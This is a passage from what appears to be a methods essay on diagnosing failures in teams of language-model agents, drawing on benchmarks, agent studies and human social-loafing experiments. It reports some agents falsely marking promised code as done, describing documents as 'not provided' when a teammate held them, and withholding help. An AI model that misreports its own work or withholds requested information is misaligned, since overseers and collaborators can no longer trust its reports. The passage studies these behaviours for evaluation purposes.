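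There is also some evidence against overload. For o3-mini, the reported number of messages per task implies only about four messages per agent per turn under automatic requests, which shouldn't be too many for a language model. But that figure may leave out some of the program's requests, and even a few requests could confuse an agent that doesn't understand where they came from. The experiment can't show whether overload was a factor, because it never varied the number of requests while holding everything else fixed.

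### Problems with the two measures

A response rate below 100 percent doesn't always mean that an agent refused. When a program answered every request, GPT-5-mini's measured response rate was only 74 percent. The perfect script scored 85 percent in a larger game with 20 agents. One likely reason is that several agents can hold the same piece. If all of them receive the request and one answers, the others don't need to, but their silence may lower the rate.

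On the other hand, a few missing replies can do a lot of damage, because a task is conjunctive: the agent needs all four pieces. Suppose an agent has to ask for all four, and each request independently has a 62 percent chance of receiving an answer. All four pieces will then arrive on the first attempt only

$$0.62^4 = 0.15$$

of the time. Repeated requests would improve on this, but the example shows why o3 could answer most requests and still complete very few tasks.

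The o3 team's reported pipeline efficiency, 44.6 percent, is lower than the measure's definition allows. Ten agents with two tasks each can have at most 20 unsubmitted tasks when the game ends. The team submitted about 34, so even if all 20 remaining tasks were ready, its pipeline efficiency would be $34/54$, or 63 percent. The measure may count a waiting task again each round. If so, a low value still shows that agents were slow to submit, but an evaluator can't use it to calculate how many tasks the team lost.

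In games with 20 agents, the paper appears to use "pipeline efficiency" to mean something different. It reports that Gemini-2.5-Pro's pipeline efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent when the team doubled in size, and presents the drop as evidence of coordination problems. But 73.2 percent is the number of tasks the larger team completed (292.6) divided by the number it should complete with perfect play (400). The same calculation gives 80.5 percent for the ten-agent team, so output per agent fell by much less than the paper's comparison suggests.

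### How much of the loss comes from sending?

Even with perfect measures, automating one side wouldn't divide a team's loss into two fixed parts. Let $y_{00}$ be the score without automation, $y_{10}$ the score with automatic requests, $y_{01}$ the score with automatic replies, and $y_{11} = 100$ the score of the perfect script. An evaluator can measure the benefit of automating replies in two ways:

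$$y_{01} - y_{00} \quad \text{or} \quad y_{11} - y_{10}.$$

For o3, the two calculations give 78 and 85 points, so most of the loss comes from the replying side either way. For o3-mini, they give 42 and 83 points. The second figure can exceed the team's entire loss in the ordinary game, about 50 points, because automatic requests made o3-mini perform worse and the second calculation includes that extra loss.

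The perfect script also submits every task, which the agents had to do themselves in both automated conditions. Another condition could automate requests and replies but leave submission to the agents. If a team did badly in that condition, the likely reason would be trouble using information it already had.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) draws finer distinctions than the one between asking and sending. It considers separately whether a message format can carry enough information, whether agents select and send the relevant evidence, and whether recipients use it correctly. In Yadav and colleagues' game, a request can name the exact piece needed, so the format and the choice of evidence should cause little trouble. In a software project, an agent might answer every request and still send the wrong details.

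### Three attempts to help

Yadav and colleagues also tried three changes to the ordinary game. For *policy*, they told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as possible. For *incentive*, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. For *limited visibility*, they hid public system messages, the agent's own earlier thoughts, and the board showing every agent's revenue.

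The average number of completed tasks was:

| Model | No change | Policy | Incentive | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |

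According to the paper's summary, clear instructions fix incompetence and small incentives fix unwillingness. Its ICML page describes these failures as models being "unable" or "unwilling" to help.

The incentive result for o3 fits this well. A bonus gives a selfish agent a reason to share, and with one the team nearly tripled its output but reached only 49 percent of the script's score. It reached 95 percent when a program sent the replies, so lack of reward can't have been the whole problem. With the bonus, the team's response rate rose only from 60 to 69 percent, while its pipeline efficiency rose from 45 to 77 percent. The bonus may have worked partly by clarifying what the agents were supposed to do. An evaluator could test this by adding a sentence of similar length that says sharing matters but offers no money.

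The policy results fit less well. With automatic replies, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash completed the fewest tasks, so they were the least competent at asking and submitting. Clear instructions gained them only 8 and 13 tasks, though they should have had the most to gain. GPT-5-mini, which already completed 95 percent of tasks with automatic replies, gained 78.

The paper is also inconsistent about GPT-5-mini. After the automation experiment, it lists the model among those that fail mainly because they don't cooperate, but when it discusses the policy instruction, it lists the model among those limited by competence. The 95 percent score makes the second label hard to defend. Since the policy tells agents to send information as well as to request and submit, GPT-5-mini may have improved because the policy made it clear that agents should answer requests.

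Limited visibility changed too many things at once to support one explanation. Hiding the revenue board could make agents less competitive, as Yadav and colleagues suggest, but hiding messages and old thoughts also leaves agents less text to read and fewer old disputes to remember. *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that longer recall can itself erode cooperation. The 15 percent drop for Claude Sonnet 4, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to the loss of useful public information, may be chance, since the model's confidence interval under limited visibility ran from about 90 to 134 tasks.

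### Withheld help without saved cost

Replies to teammates count as effort, so an agent that could send a piece of information and decides not to shows a kind of effort loss. This differs somewhat from the usual kind, in which people who pull less hard on a rope spare themselves some work. An agent in this game gains nothing by withholding information, and may even do more work. The o3 team sent roughly 1,000 messages to complete 34 tasks, while Gemini-2.5-Pro sent about 500 and completed 161, so an evaluator who counted messages would conclude that o3 made the greater effort.

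*Withheld help* is a clearer name for this. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because reducing what agents lose by replying won't help if they already lose nothing. A bonus, a clearer instruction, or telling agents that they keep whatever they send might help.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), by contrast, an agent has to pay to acquire information for another agent. The researchers separately measure whether it acquires the information, whether it communicates it, and whether the other agent uses it. An agent that acquires nothing avoids the cost, so this game is closer to ordinary shirking. If a model helps when help is free but stops when it has to pay, the cost is probably the reason. If it refuses in both cases, the evaluator should look for another reason, such as competitiveness or confusion about the rules.

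If the agent never noticed the request, the missing piece belongs under coordination loss instead. Yadav and colleagues' design can't separate these cases by itself, but a few changes would bring it closer:

1. Test one agent at a time, with nine scripted teammates. Then no backlog can build up because other copies of the model are also failing.
2. Have a program submit the tested agent's tasks, so that answering requests is its only job.
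3. State in the prompt that the sender keeps a copy of everything it sends.
4. Send each request once, to one holder, and vary the number that arrive per turn.

If the agent answers 98 percent of requests that arrive one at a time but only 60 percent when ten arrive together, it is probably having trouble with the volume. If it answers 60 percent in both cases, overload is an unlikely explanation, and refusal becomes more plausible. The evaluator would still want to check that the agent can fill in a reply correctly, perhaps by having it copy the same details into a form with no teammates involved.

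### Kitchens where nobody needs help

An evaluator can also remove the need for help. This is easiest to see in Overcooked, a video game researchers often use to test teamwork, in which players prepare meals in a shared kitchen.

In *Collab-Overcooked*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began by making help compulsory. They split the kitchen between a chef and an assistant, who could reach different ingredients and equipment and had to pass things across a counter. Only one of them knew the recipe. Sun and colleagues objected that in earlier tests one agent could often do the whole job, so a good score didn't show that the agents had worked together. In Collab-Overcooked, harder recipes required more exchanges. GPT-4o completed 94 percent of the easiest recipes and 4 percent of the hardest.

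Sun and colleagues score how often an agent's request moves the recipe forward, and how often a response does, to see which side of an exchange fails. This needs no automation, but the scores aren't independent. Both formulas, as written, divide by the number of exchanges the recipe requires, so an assistant that never receives a usable request also gets a lower response score. Scripted requests would solve this problem, provided they didn't overload the assistant.

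*Beyond Task Success* adds layouts in which either agent can finish the dish alone, so an agent that ignores its partner delays the dish but no longer prevents it. These layouts also let the evaluator measure what each agent does by itself, which was impossible in the information game. Across three families of models, teams often completed the task but still repeated work, answered requests late or never answered them. The success rate didn't reveal these problems because the dish still got finished.

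*Who Is Helping Whom?*, a study of Overcooked teams of one person and one AI agent, similarly found that teams with high scores often showed little dependence between the partners' actions. The score alone was therefore poor evidence that they were cooperating.

When either agent can finish the task alone, the evaluator needs to measure speed. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses an open kitchen where both agents know the recipe and can reach everything, but only one can use a given station at a time. Nearly every method tested delivered a dish in almost every run, so the paper counts how many dishes a team delivers in 50 steps.

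Suppose each agent delivers four dishes alone, and together they deliver five. Their potential may be less than eight because they share the stove. If the best scripted pair delivers seven in the same kitchen, the process loss is two dishes. The evaluator can pair one agent with a script that keeps to a fixed schedule and leaves the stove free long enough to cook four dishes. If the agent still delivers four, it is working as it does alone, and the loss in the real team probably comes from the two agents getting in each other's way. If it delivers only two and spends the rest of the time standing beside a free stove, it has probably left the cooking to its partner.

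## Reading transcripts for the cause of failure

Pseudo-teams and scripted teammates require new runs, but an evaluator often has to diagnose a failure from existing transcripts alone. Transcripts can reveal things that scores don't, such as a question that nobody answered. However, almost any long transcript of a failed run contains something that looks like the cause, and a reader who already suspects laziness or poor communication will probably find signs of it.

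### Labelling acts before causes

Social scientists reduce this risk by defining a fixed set of labels and recording which ones apply to each transcript. An evaluator of language-model teams can do the same:

1. Draft the labels on one batch of transcripts, then fix them before reading the rest.
2. Hide from the annotators which condition each run came from and whether it succeeded.
3. Label acts first. "Received a direct question and sent no reply within three turns" is an act. "Left the work to a teammate because nobody felt responsible" is a cause, and annotators should propose causes only once the acts are on record.
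4. Have at least two people label a sample independently, and compare any AI judge with them.
5. Label successful runs in the same way.

The last step is easy to skip, and skipping it can ruin the analysis. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, labelled 3,211 failed debates between language models and 500 successful ones. Of the successful debates, 91.2 percent contained at least one error. The table shows how often some of the errors occurred:

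| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after correction | 8% | 60% |
| Any failure to recover from a mistake | 37% | 94% |

Faulty reasoning appeared in a third of the failed debates, but it was just as common in the successful ones, so it can't explain why some debates failed and others didn't. Someone who read only the failures might well blame it. Faulty reasoning could still make every debate worse than a solo run. To check that, the evaluator would have to label solo runs too.

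The last row is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. Knowing the outcome may also have influenced the labels. Pitre and colleagues report hiding the outcome from the annotating model for successful debates, but they developed their labels for failed debates from summaries of how each one had failed.

Three people labelled each of 200 failed debates to check the automatic labels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the automatic labels scored 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for specific errors. Because the check covered only failed debates, it doesn't show how often the automatic labels include errors in successful debates that a person would not find.

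Raw agreement can also flatter a judge. If two annotators each blame poor coordination in 90 percent of runs, they will agree 82 percent of the time even if they label at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For these annotators, 96 percent agreement gives a kappa of only $0.14/0.18 = 0.78$. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that Cemri and colleagues reached 0.88 when they sorted the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types.

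Some studies assign each failure a single decisive cause. *Sanzaru* (2026) does this for a bomb-defusal game. GPT-5.6-Luna solved the game 90 percent of the time when one agent had all the information, but 41 percent when the information was split among three agents. Stronger teams tended to establish a working protocol and fail later, and the study attributes 60 percent of Gemini-3.8-Flash's losses to reasoning errors.

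Such percentages are easy to misread, because a team can fail at a late stage only if it gets through the early ones. Suppose communication breaks down in 40 of 100 runs, and half of the other 60 fail through bad reasoning. Reasoning then accounts for 30 of 70 failures, or 43 percent. If better messages reduce the breakdowns to 10 and half of the remaining 90 runs still fail through bad reasoning, reasoning accounts for 45 of 55 failures, or 82 percent, although the agents reason no worse than before.

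### Pairs of programmers

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents much like those in the coding team. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent has to add a different feature to the same code, and the two features often require changes in the same places. The agents can message each other at any time but can't see each other's files. A program then merges their work, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

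| Model | Tasks solved solo | Tasks solved in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

A solo agent never has to merge anyone else's work, so the gap includes the performance lost by splitting the job. That loss needn't be large. In the paper's conference version, Khatua and colleagues report that human pairs solved nine out of ten tasks under constraints that limited agents to three out of ten. They also report that the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

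Inability to build the features therefore can't explain most of the failures, though it may explain some. If an agent considered able to build a feature succeeds in 80 percent of attempts, both agents in a pair will succeed only 64 percent of the time, even if they don't interfere with each other.

A similar calculation applies to larger teams. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each new agent adds another feature that has to work, and each feature has the same independent chance of working as in the pairs, success should fall to 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four, so only the rest of the decline needs another explanation.

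The gap has also narrowed. CooperBench (2026) posted a rerun in May, apparently with GPT-5.5, in which solo agents solved 56 percent of tasks and pairs that shared a version-control system solved 51 percent. The agent software had also changed, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone. Sharing the code created a new problem in 32 percent of pairs, where the agents copied each other's changes until both submitted the same patch, typically with only one of the two features in it.

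### What the labels leave out

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues had GPT-5 label every failed run with symptoms such as duplicated work, incompatible designs, unanswered questions and broken commitments. One symptom, repetitive status messages, had a frequency of 14.7 percent. Human experts independently labelled 50 runs and agreed with GPT-5 on 48.

The judge could assign a coordination symptom only if it found evidence in the agents' conversation. If the evidence was only in the code or the error messages, the failure counted as an individual agent's bad implementation. This rule prevents the judge from inventing misunderstandings, but it also makes the judge miss those the agents never discuss. If two agents rewrote the same function without mentioning it, the failure would be labeled bad implementation. An agent that stopped halfway through its feature without saying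 so would get the same label, because the scheme has no label for low effort. The symptoms therefore can't show how much of the gap came from reduced effort.

For the underlying causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs themselves and assigned each to one of three groups:

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent clearly announced its work, but its partner acted as though that work didn't exist |
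| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | The agents failed to share information or answer each other |

The agreement on 48 of 50 runs covers the symptoms but not these causes, which require much more interpretation. With only 50 runs, the order of the three could also be due to chance.

Failures of expectation fit coordination loss best, since both agents did their work but the results conflicted. An unanswered question is harder to classify, because the partner may have received it too late, which is coordination loss, or read it and not made the effort to reply, which is effort loss.

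### A broken promise

Broken promises are harder still. In one of the paper's examples, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 of a file and later reported, with a tick, that it had finished. The merged code didn't contain the check. The agent's partner had relied on the check being there because it couldn't look at the agent's files.

The conversation alone can't show whether this was a coordination failure, an effort failure or a competence shortfall. The evaluator needs the agent's own files from before the merge, its tool calls, and a record of what it does alone:

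| What the evaluator finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote the check, and it disappeared in the merge | Coordination loss |
| The agent dropped the check because it misread a message as a change of plan | Coordination loss |
| The agent tried to add the check, and the edit failed as such edits often do when it works alone | Competence shortfall |
| The agent never tried, though it had actions left and reliably makes such edits alone | Effort loss |
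| The agent never tried, and also forgets items on its own to-do lists | Competence shortfall |
| The agent ran out of actions after a long exchange of messages | Coordination loss, if the messages were necessary |

For the two rows about an agent that never tried, the evaluator can have the agent write a plan and carry it out alone. Suppose it skips 10 percent of the steps it plans alone and 30 percent of those it promises to a partner. The extra 20 percentage points may come from effort loss or from the added messages in its context, so the evaluator should repeat the solo runs with irrelevant messages of the same length.

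Even a clear case of low effort can cause coordination loss. If an agent skips one piece of work it promised to do, and three of its partner's pieces fail because they depend on the missing piece, the usual accounting records an effort loss of one and a coordination loss of three, since the partner completed its work. Yet getting the first agent to do what it promised would recover all four pieces.

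### One agent per person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each work for a different person but share a resource. In one environment, researchers' agents share a token budget for running jobs. In the others, agents compete for test machines before a software release, book urgent patients into a full clinic calendar, or arrange a group order or booking. The paper compares a *coordinator*, a single agent that receives everyone's requests, with teams whose agents can message one another.

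| Environment | Measure | Opus 5: team / coordinator | Sonnet 5: team / coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of best possible value | 30% / 64% | 12% / 32% |
| Software release | Share of best possible value | 81% / 92% | 78% / 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% / 84.3% | 65.3% / 74.2% |
| Group orders | One person's explicit request honoured | About half the coordinator's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

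The coordinator has all the information in one place and no rival users, so its score doesn't measure the team's potential performance. An agent that puts its own user first isn't loafing, because nobody gave the agents a common goal. The transcripts and logs are more informative than the gap between the coordinator's score and the team's.

As teams in the token-budget environment grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. Only about two to four agents acted, whatever the size of the team.

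Demand exceeded the budget, so even the best plan might have left many agents with nothing to run. Before attributing low participation to social loafing, the evaluator should compare it with the number of agents active under the best plan. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed even the coordinator. The agents may therefore have held back because nobody had decided whose jobs came first.

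Tokens spent on jobs that never finished are easier to classify. The agents started these jobs but didn't finish them, often because they had collectively started more than the budget allowed them to complete. These tokens count as coordination loss unless an agent abandoned a job it could have completed.

The clearest coordination failure occurred in the group orders. For instance, one user might ask for only a side dish, and the team succeeded if the final order respected that request. In 94 to 99 percent of completed team runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent of runs, because messages could wait in a queue while the agent was acting. Someone reading only the message log could wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the request, when it had not seen the request before ordering.

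Of Opus 5's failed runs, 73.1 percent succeeded when rerun with the order blocked until the agent had read its messages, and 45.5 percent succeeded when rerun without the block. Late messages therefore don't explain all of the failures that disappeared. They also don't explain every failure in the original runs, because the final order matched the request only 56 to 68 percent of the time even when the request was in context.

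Failures in the clinic often had a cause other than missing information. When urgency details arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team missed a patient, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact at its last action 57 percent of the time. The agent typically booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call raised the team's success from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. So what an annotator might call a half-hearted effort may have been agents misjudging how far they were supposed to go for an urgent patient. The coordinator reached 84.3 percent without those instructions, so comparing it with the improved team isn't fair.

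Another behaviour in the clinic shows how software can turn apparent idleness into a coordination failure. In teams that couldn't exchange messages, GPT-5.6-terra's agents often gave empty replies. After five in a row, the program running the experiment retired the agent for the rest of the run, so it could no longer answer calls, whatever the reason for its empty replies. Patients then called back, and 75 calls went unanswered.

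Paliskara and colleagues scored all outcomes mechanically from the logs, but used Claude models to judge whether agents had fabricated claims or interfered with a teammate's jobs without consent. They acknowledge that they didn't validate these judges against human judgments, so the counts of fabrication and interference deserve less confidence than the outcome scores.

### When withholding is part of the job

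Agents that represent different people may have good reason to withhold information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents had private files and instructions. It sorts the failures into 20 types under four headings: finding and using teammates, keeping records consistent, checking claims, and conduct.

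Unlike Khatua's group, they define a failure relative to the person each agent represents. A negotiator should conceal the lowest price its client would accept, but a compliance agent that conceals a security breach has failed. An evaluator therefore has to establish whom the agent was supposed to help before counting a withheld answer as reduced effort.

The two 2026 studies of private information found some of the same behaviour. Shekkizhar and colleagues often saw a lead agent submit its report before teammates had replied, much as the ordering agents checked out with unread messages. Some reports also described documents as "not provided" when a teammate had them and nobody had asked for them. One antitrust agent did this with an expert witness's report. A reader can't tell from such a statement whether the agent made a mistake, didn't bother to ask, or lied. Shekkizhar and colleagues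 conclude that evaluators can rule out deception only by checking the logs of what each agent could see and did.

In the transcripts, no agent fetched a document again to check a teammate's factual claim. This can't explain why some runs fail, because it was true of every run. It also may not be a sign of reduced effort in teams, since the agents may not recheck such facts when they work alone either.

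An evaluator can use the taxonomy to decide which failures to look for, but not to estimate how common they are. Its labels rely partly on automated tagging, and Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims only about which failures occur.

### Dividing a gap with mediation analysis

Once annotators have counted some behaviour, an evaluator may want to know how much of the team's loss it explains. *Mediation analysis* estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Let $X$ be 1 for a team and 0 for agents working separately, let $M$ be the behaviour, and let $Y$ be the score. The simplest version fits two equations:

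$$M = i_M + aX, \qquad Y = i_Y + c'X + bM.$$

The team changes the behaviour by $a$, and each unit of the behaviour changes the score by $b$. The total effect of working as a team is

$$c = ab + c',$$

where $ab$ is the part that passes through the behaviour and $c'$ is everything else.

Suppose the four coding agents run a total of 120 tests an hour when they work separately and 90 as a team, so $a = -30$. Among runs of the same kind, each additional test is associated with 0.2 more finished subtasks, so $b = 0.2$. The agents finish 18 fewer subtasks as a team than separately. Reduced testing appears to explain $30 \times 0.2 = 6$ of those 18, or a third, and leaves 12 unexplained.

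The calculation is valid only if nothing unmeasured affects both the testing and the score. Suppose some runs contain easier subtasks. Agents in those runs finish more subtasks and have more time for tests, so part of the 0.2 reflects the easier subtasks rather than the effect of testing. If an additional test adds only 0.05 subtasks, reduced testing explains 1.5 of the 18. Randomly assigning runs to team or solo conditions doesn't solve this, because it doesn't randomize the number of tests.

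Paliskara and colleagues use a related method to study why larger teams scored lower in the token-budget environment. They first estimate the effect of team size on the score, then add participation, the time of the first action, and the share of tokens spent on unfinished jobs to see how much of the size effect remains. They find that all three are associated with the lower scores, especially the unfinished work.

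This is weak evidence of cause for two reasons. The larger teams faced different scenarios, and a tighter budget could reduce both participation and the score. Spending on unfinished jobs is also close to being part of the score, since tokens spent on those jobs can't go toward finishing others. Measuring that spending may accurately show where the value was lost without showing why the agents spent their tokens that way.

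### The remaining 53 percent

*The Cost of Coordination* applies mediation analysis to situation puzzles, in which a solver reconstructs a strange story by questioning a host who knows the answer. In 82 runs, teams of two GPT-4o agents solved the puzzles less accurately than single agents. The teams' questions covered a broad range of topics and were as good as the single agents' questions, but the teams asked fewer because the two agents spent time talking to each other.

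The analysis attributes 47 percent of the deficit to this drop in questions, which the paper calls a protocol failure. It calls the other 53 percent a residual coordination cost, consistent with the agents being worse at combining the answers.

The first part has a measured mechanism, though it depends on the same assumption about common causes. If an easier puzzle leads to both livelier questioning and a better score, the analysis overestimates the effect of the questions. The second part is what remained after accounting for the time limit and the number and quality of questions. Poor integration of the answers could produce it, but so could conformity, less careful thought about each answer, or an imperfect measure of question quality. Calling it a coordination failure assumes a cause that the analysis hasn't established. To test the paper's explanation, an evaluator could give solo agents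 and teams the same completed list of questions and answers and ask each to work out the story.

Doubling the time increased the number of questions in both conditions but left the ratio between teams and solo agents unchanged. The paper concludes that the teams' shortfall is structural, since they didn't catch up when given more time. The unchanged ratio is evidence against a fixed start-up delay, but it doesn't distinguish coordination failures from reduced effort, because agents that always worked 20 percent less hard would also produce a constant ratio.

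### Reasoning as evidence of motive

Transcripts often include the agent's private reasoning, but that reasoning needn't describe the process that led to the action. A line such as "my partner will handle the tests" suggests loafing but doesn't prove it. Written reasoning can also omit work the model did, as GPT-5.4's did in one of Shehata and Li's control conditions.

The reasons agents give for their behavior can be misleading. In a study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents that contacted nobody sometimes explained that the other agents were "peer specialists with no role in this deliverable". Yet whether agents made contact depended mostly on whether the task description named the documents that teammates held. Naming the documents did not make the teammates more relevant, so the explanation left out what had made the difference.

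An agent's reasoning is better evidence of what it knew than of what it wanted. If the reasoning quotes a teammate's request, the agent received the request, and late delivery can't explain why it didn't reply. If the reasoning doesn't mention the request, the agent may still have read it, so the evaluator should check whether the request was in the agent's context.

Evaluators should treat a stated motive as a prediction of how the agent will behave when circumstances change. If the bargaining language that *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found in o3's private thoughts reflects its motive, o3 should share more once the prompt makes clear that information has no exchange value. Likewise, an agent that says it is leaving the tests to its partner should start running them when it learns that the partner can't. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the evaluator should doubt the stated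 motive, even if the agent stated it plainly.

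## Changing responsibility or communication and watching which one helps

An evaluator who infers a motive from a transcript is still guessing. She can test the guess by running the team twice more, once with a change that should raise effort, such as scoring each agent's own work, and once with a change that should improve coordination, such as locking any file that an agent is editing. If locking files raises the coding team's score from 22 to 36 and individual scoring leaves it at 22, conflicting edits probably caused most of the loss.

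Other treatments for effort include making one agent solely responsible for a job, telling it that no teammate will do its share, and rewarding it for helping, as *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* did with a sharing bonus. Other treatments for coordination include a message channel, a written specification of how the parts must fit together, and a fixed order of turns.

A treatment can raise the score without fixing what originally lowered it. Suppose the four agents already write 40 subtasks' worth of code, as they do alone, and clashes waste 45 percent of it. Individual scoring leads them to write 50 subtasks' worth, clashes still waste 45 percent, and the score rises from 22 to 27.5. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the agents had been holding back. She can catch this mistake by giving the agents the same scoring instructions when they work alone. If their solo total also rises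 from 40 to 50, the team is still completing only 55 percent of what its members complete alone.

If a change doesn't improve the team's score, the evaluator should check whether it took effect. A file lock should reduce the number of overwritten files, and individual scoring should increase the work each agent does. A language model may disregard a sentence about scoring, and then an unchanged team score doesn't show whether the agents were reducing their effort.

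### Making each person's work visible

In the headphone experiment of Latané and colleagues, the experimenters could tell whose shout they were measuring only when a man shouted alone. In *Identifiability as a Deterrent to Social Loafing*, Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981) ran two cheering experiments that varied whether people believed their individual output could be identified. People who believed it always could be shouted as hard in groups as they did alone. Those who believed it never could be made less effort both alone and in groups.

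People shouting alone also made less effort when nobody could identify their results, and this matters as much as the recovery in groups. If being in a group were the only reason people slacked, those shouting alone should have made a full effort whether or not their results could be identified.

*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reports that Harkins and Jackson found in 1985 that identifiability reduces free riding only if people believe that someone could compare their output with other members' output. The members of the coding team all write different functions, so the evaluator should tell each agent what she will compare its work with, such as its own solo record.

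Harkins and Petty (1982) increased people's effort without identifying who contributed what. They asked people to think of uses for an object, write them on cards and drop the cards into a shared container. People produced more ideas when they believed that each member had a different object than when they believed that everyone had the same one. An agent might likewise do more if it learns that no other agent has its subtasks, even if its score stays anonymous.

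### Brainstorming and waiting for a turn

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Diehl and Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments comparing real groups with nominal ones, in which people worked alone and their ideas were pooled. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments. People in the real groups might have been free riding, since they expected the experimenter to assess only the group's total. They might also have lost ideas while waiting for others to finish speaking.

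To test free riding, Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 German high-school students to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. The students worked for 15 minutes, in groups of four or alone. Half of them expected the experimenters to assess each person's own ideas, and the other half expected an assessment of four people's pooled ideas. The averages below count each idea once per four people:

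| | Personal assessment | Pooled assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Real groups | 32.3 | 23.7 |
| Nominal groups | 84.3 | 64.7 |
| Real groups as a share of nominal | 38% | 37% |

People who brainstorm alone normally expect personal assessment, and people in groups expect pooled assessment, so the usual gap is between 84.3 ideas for nominal groups and 23.7 for real groups, or about 61 ideas. Personal assessment raised the real groups' output by about 9 ideas, or 14 percent of the gap. Pooled assessment lowered the nominal groups' output by about 20, or 32 percent of the gap. The share attributed to free riding therefore depends on which type of group has its assessment changed. But when both types expected the same kind of assessment, the real groups still produced less than two-fifths as many ideas as the nominal groups, so free riding can't have been the main cause.

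There were only three groups in each condition, so the exact shares mean little. The treatment was also weaker than planned, because five of the 24 students in the personal-assessment conditions thought their ideas would count only as part of a pool. Diehl and Stroebe acknowledge that comparing two causes depends on how strongly the experiment manipulates each one. They also suggest that free riding may matter less here than in rope pulling because offering ideas takes little effort, so people save little by stopping.

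Personal assessment can also reduce output. In another experiment, students working alone under personal assessment produced 102 ideas per four people, but only 66 when they also expected judges and fellow students to evaluate them. Under pooled assessment, the same expectation made almost no difference (82 and 78). Diehl and Stroebe attribute the drop to students worrying about quality and censoring themselves. An agent that learns that someone will grade its own code may similarly spend its budget polishing two functions instead of writing ten, which would lower its score even though its effort had not fallen.

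Testing the effect of waiting was harder, because people can't hold a conversation without taking turns. Diehl and Stroebe therefore imposed turns on people who were working alone. Four students sat in separate rooms, and whenever one spoke, a light came on in every room. Some students could speak only when no light was on. All of them expected to be assessed individually.

| Condition | Ideas per four people |
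|---|---|
| Face-to-face group | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing the others | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing nobody | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, with instructions to ignore the lights | 102.7 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | 106.0 |

Waiting for a turn cut output by more than half, even when students didn't hear anyone else's ideas. A lack of time alone doesn't explain the drop, since the face-to-face groups talked for only 73 percent of the session.

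Diehl and Stroebe suggest that this apparently pure coordination loss could instead come from turn-taking reducing effort. A person brainstorming alone may feel obliged to fill the 15 minutes, whereas a person who sees others talking can relax and leave it to them. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014) still names turn-taking as the major cause of the loss, and describes how researchers later developed a cognitive model to explain why it does so much harm. The experiment showed that the turn-taking rule does the damage, but not whether it makes people lose thoughts or motivation.

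An evaluator can copy the design by recording how long each coding agent waits for files in a team run and imposing the same waits on the agent when it works alone. If the agent then finishes as little as it did in the team, waiting is enough to explain the drop. A neutral message such as "file unavailable" is better for the solo run than one that mentions teammates, because mentioning them could reduce effort by itself.

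### A manager, eight coders and a sepsis classifier

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) applied a dozen treatments to the same team of language-model agents. A manager divided a programming job into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model and shared a folder, but the coders couldn't message one another.

Their job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for at most 14.

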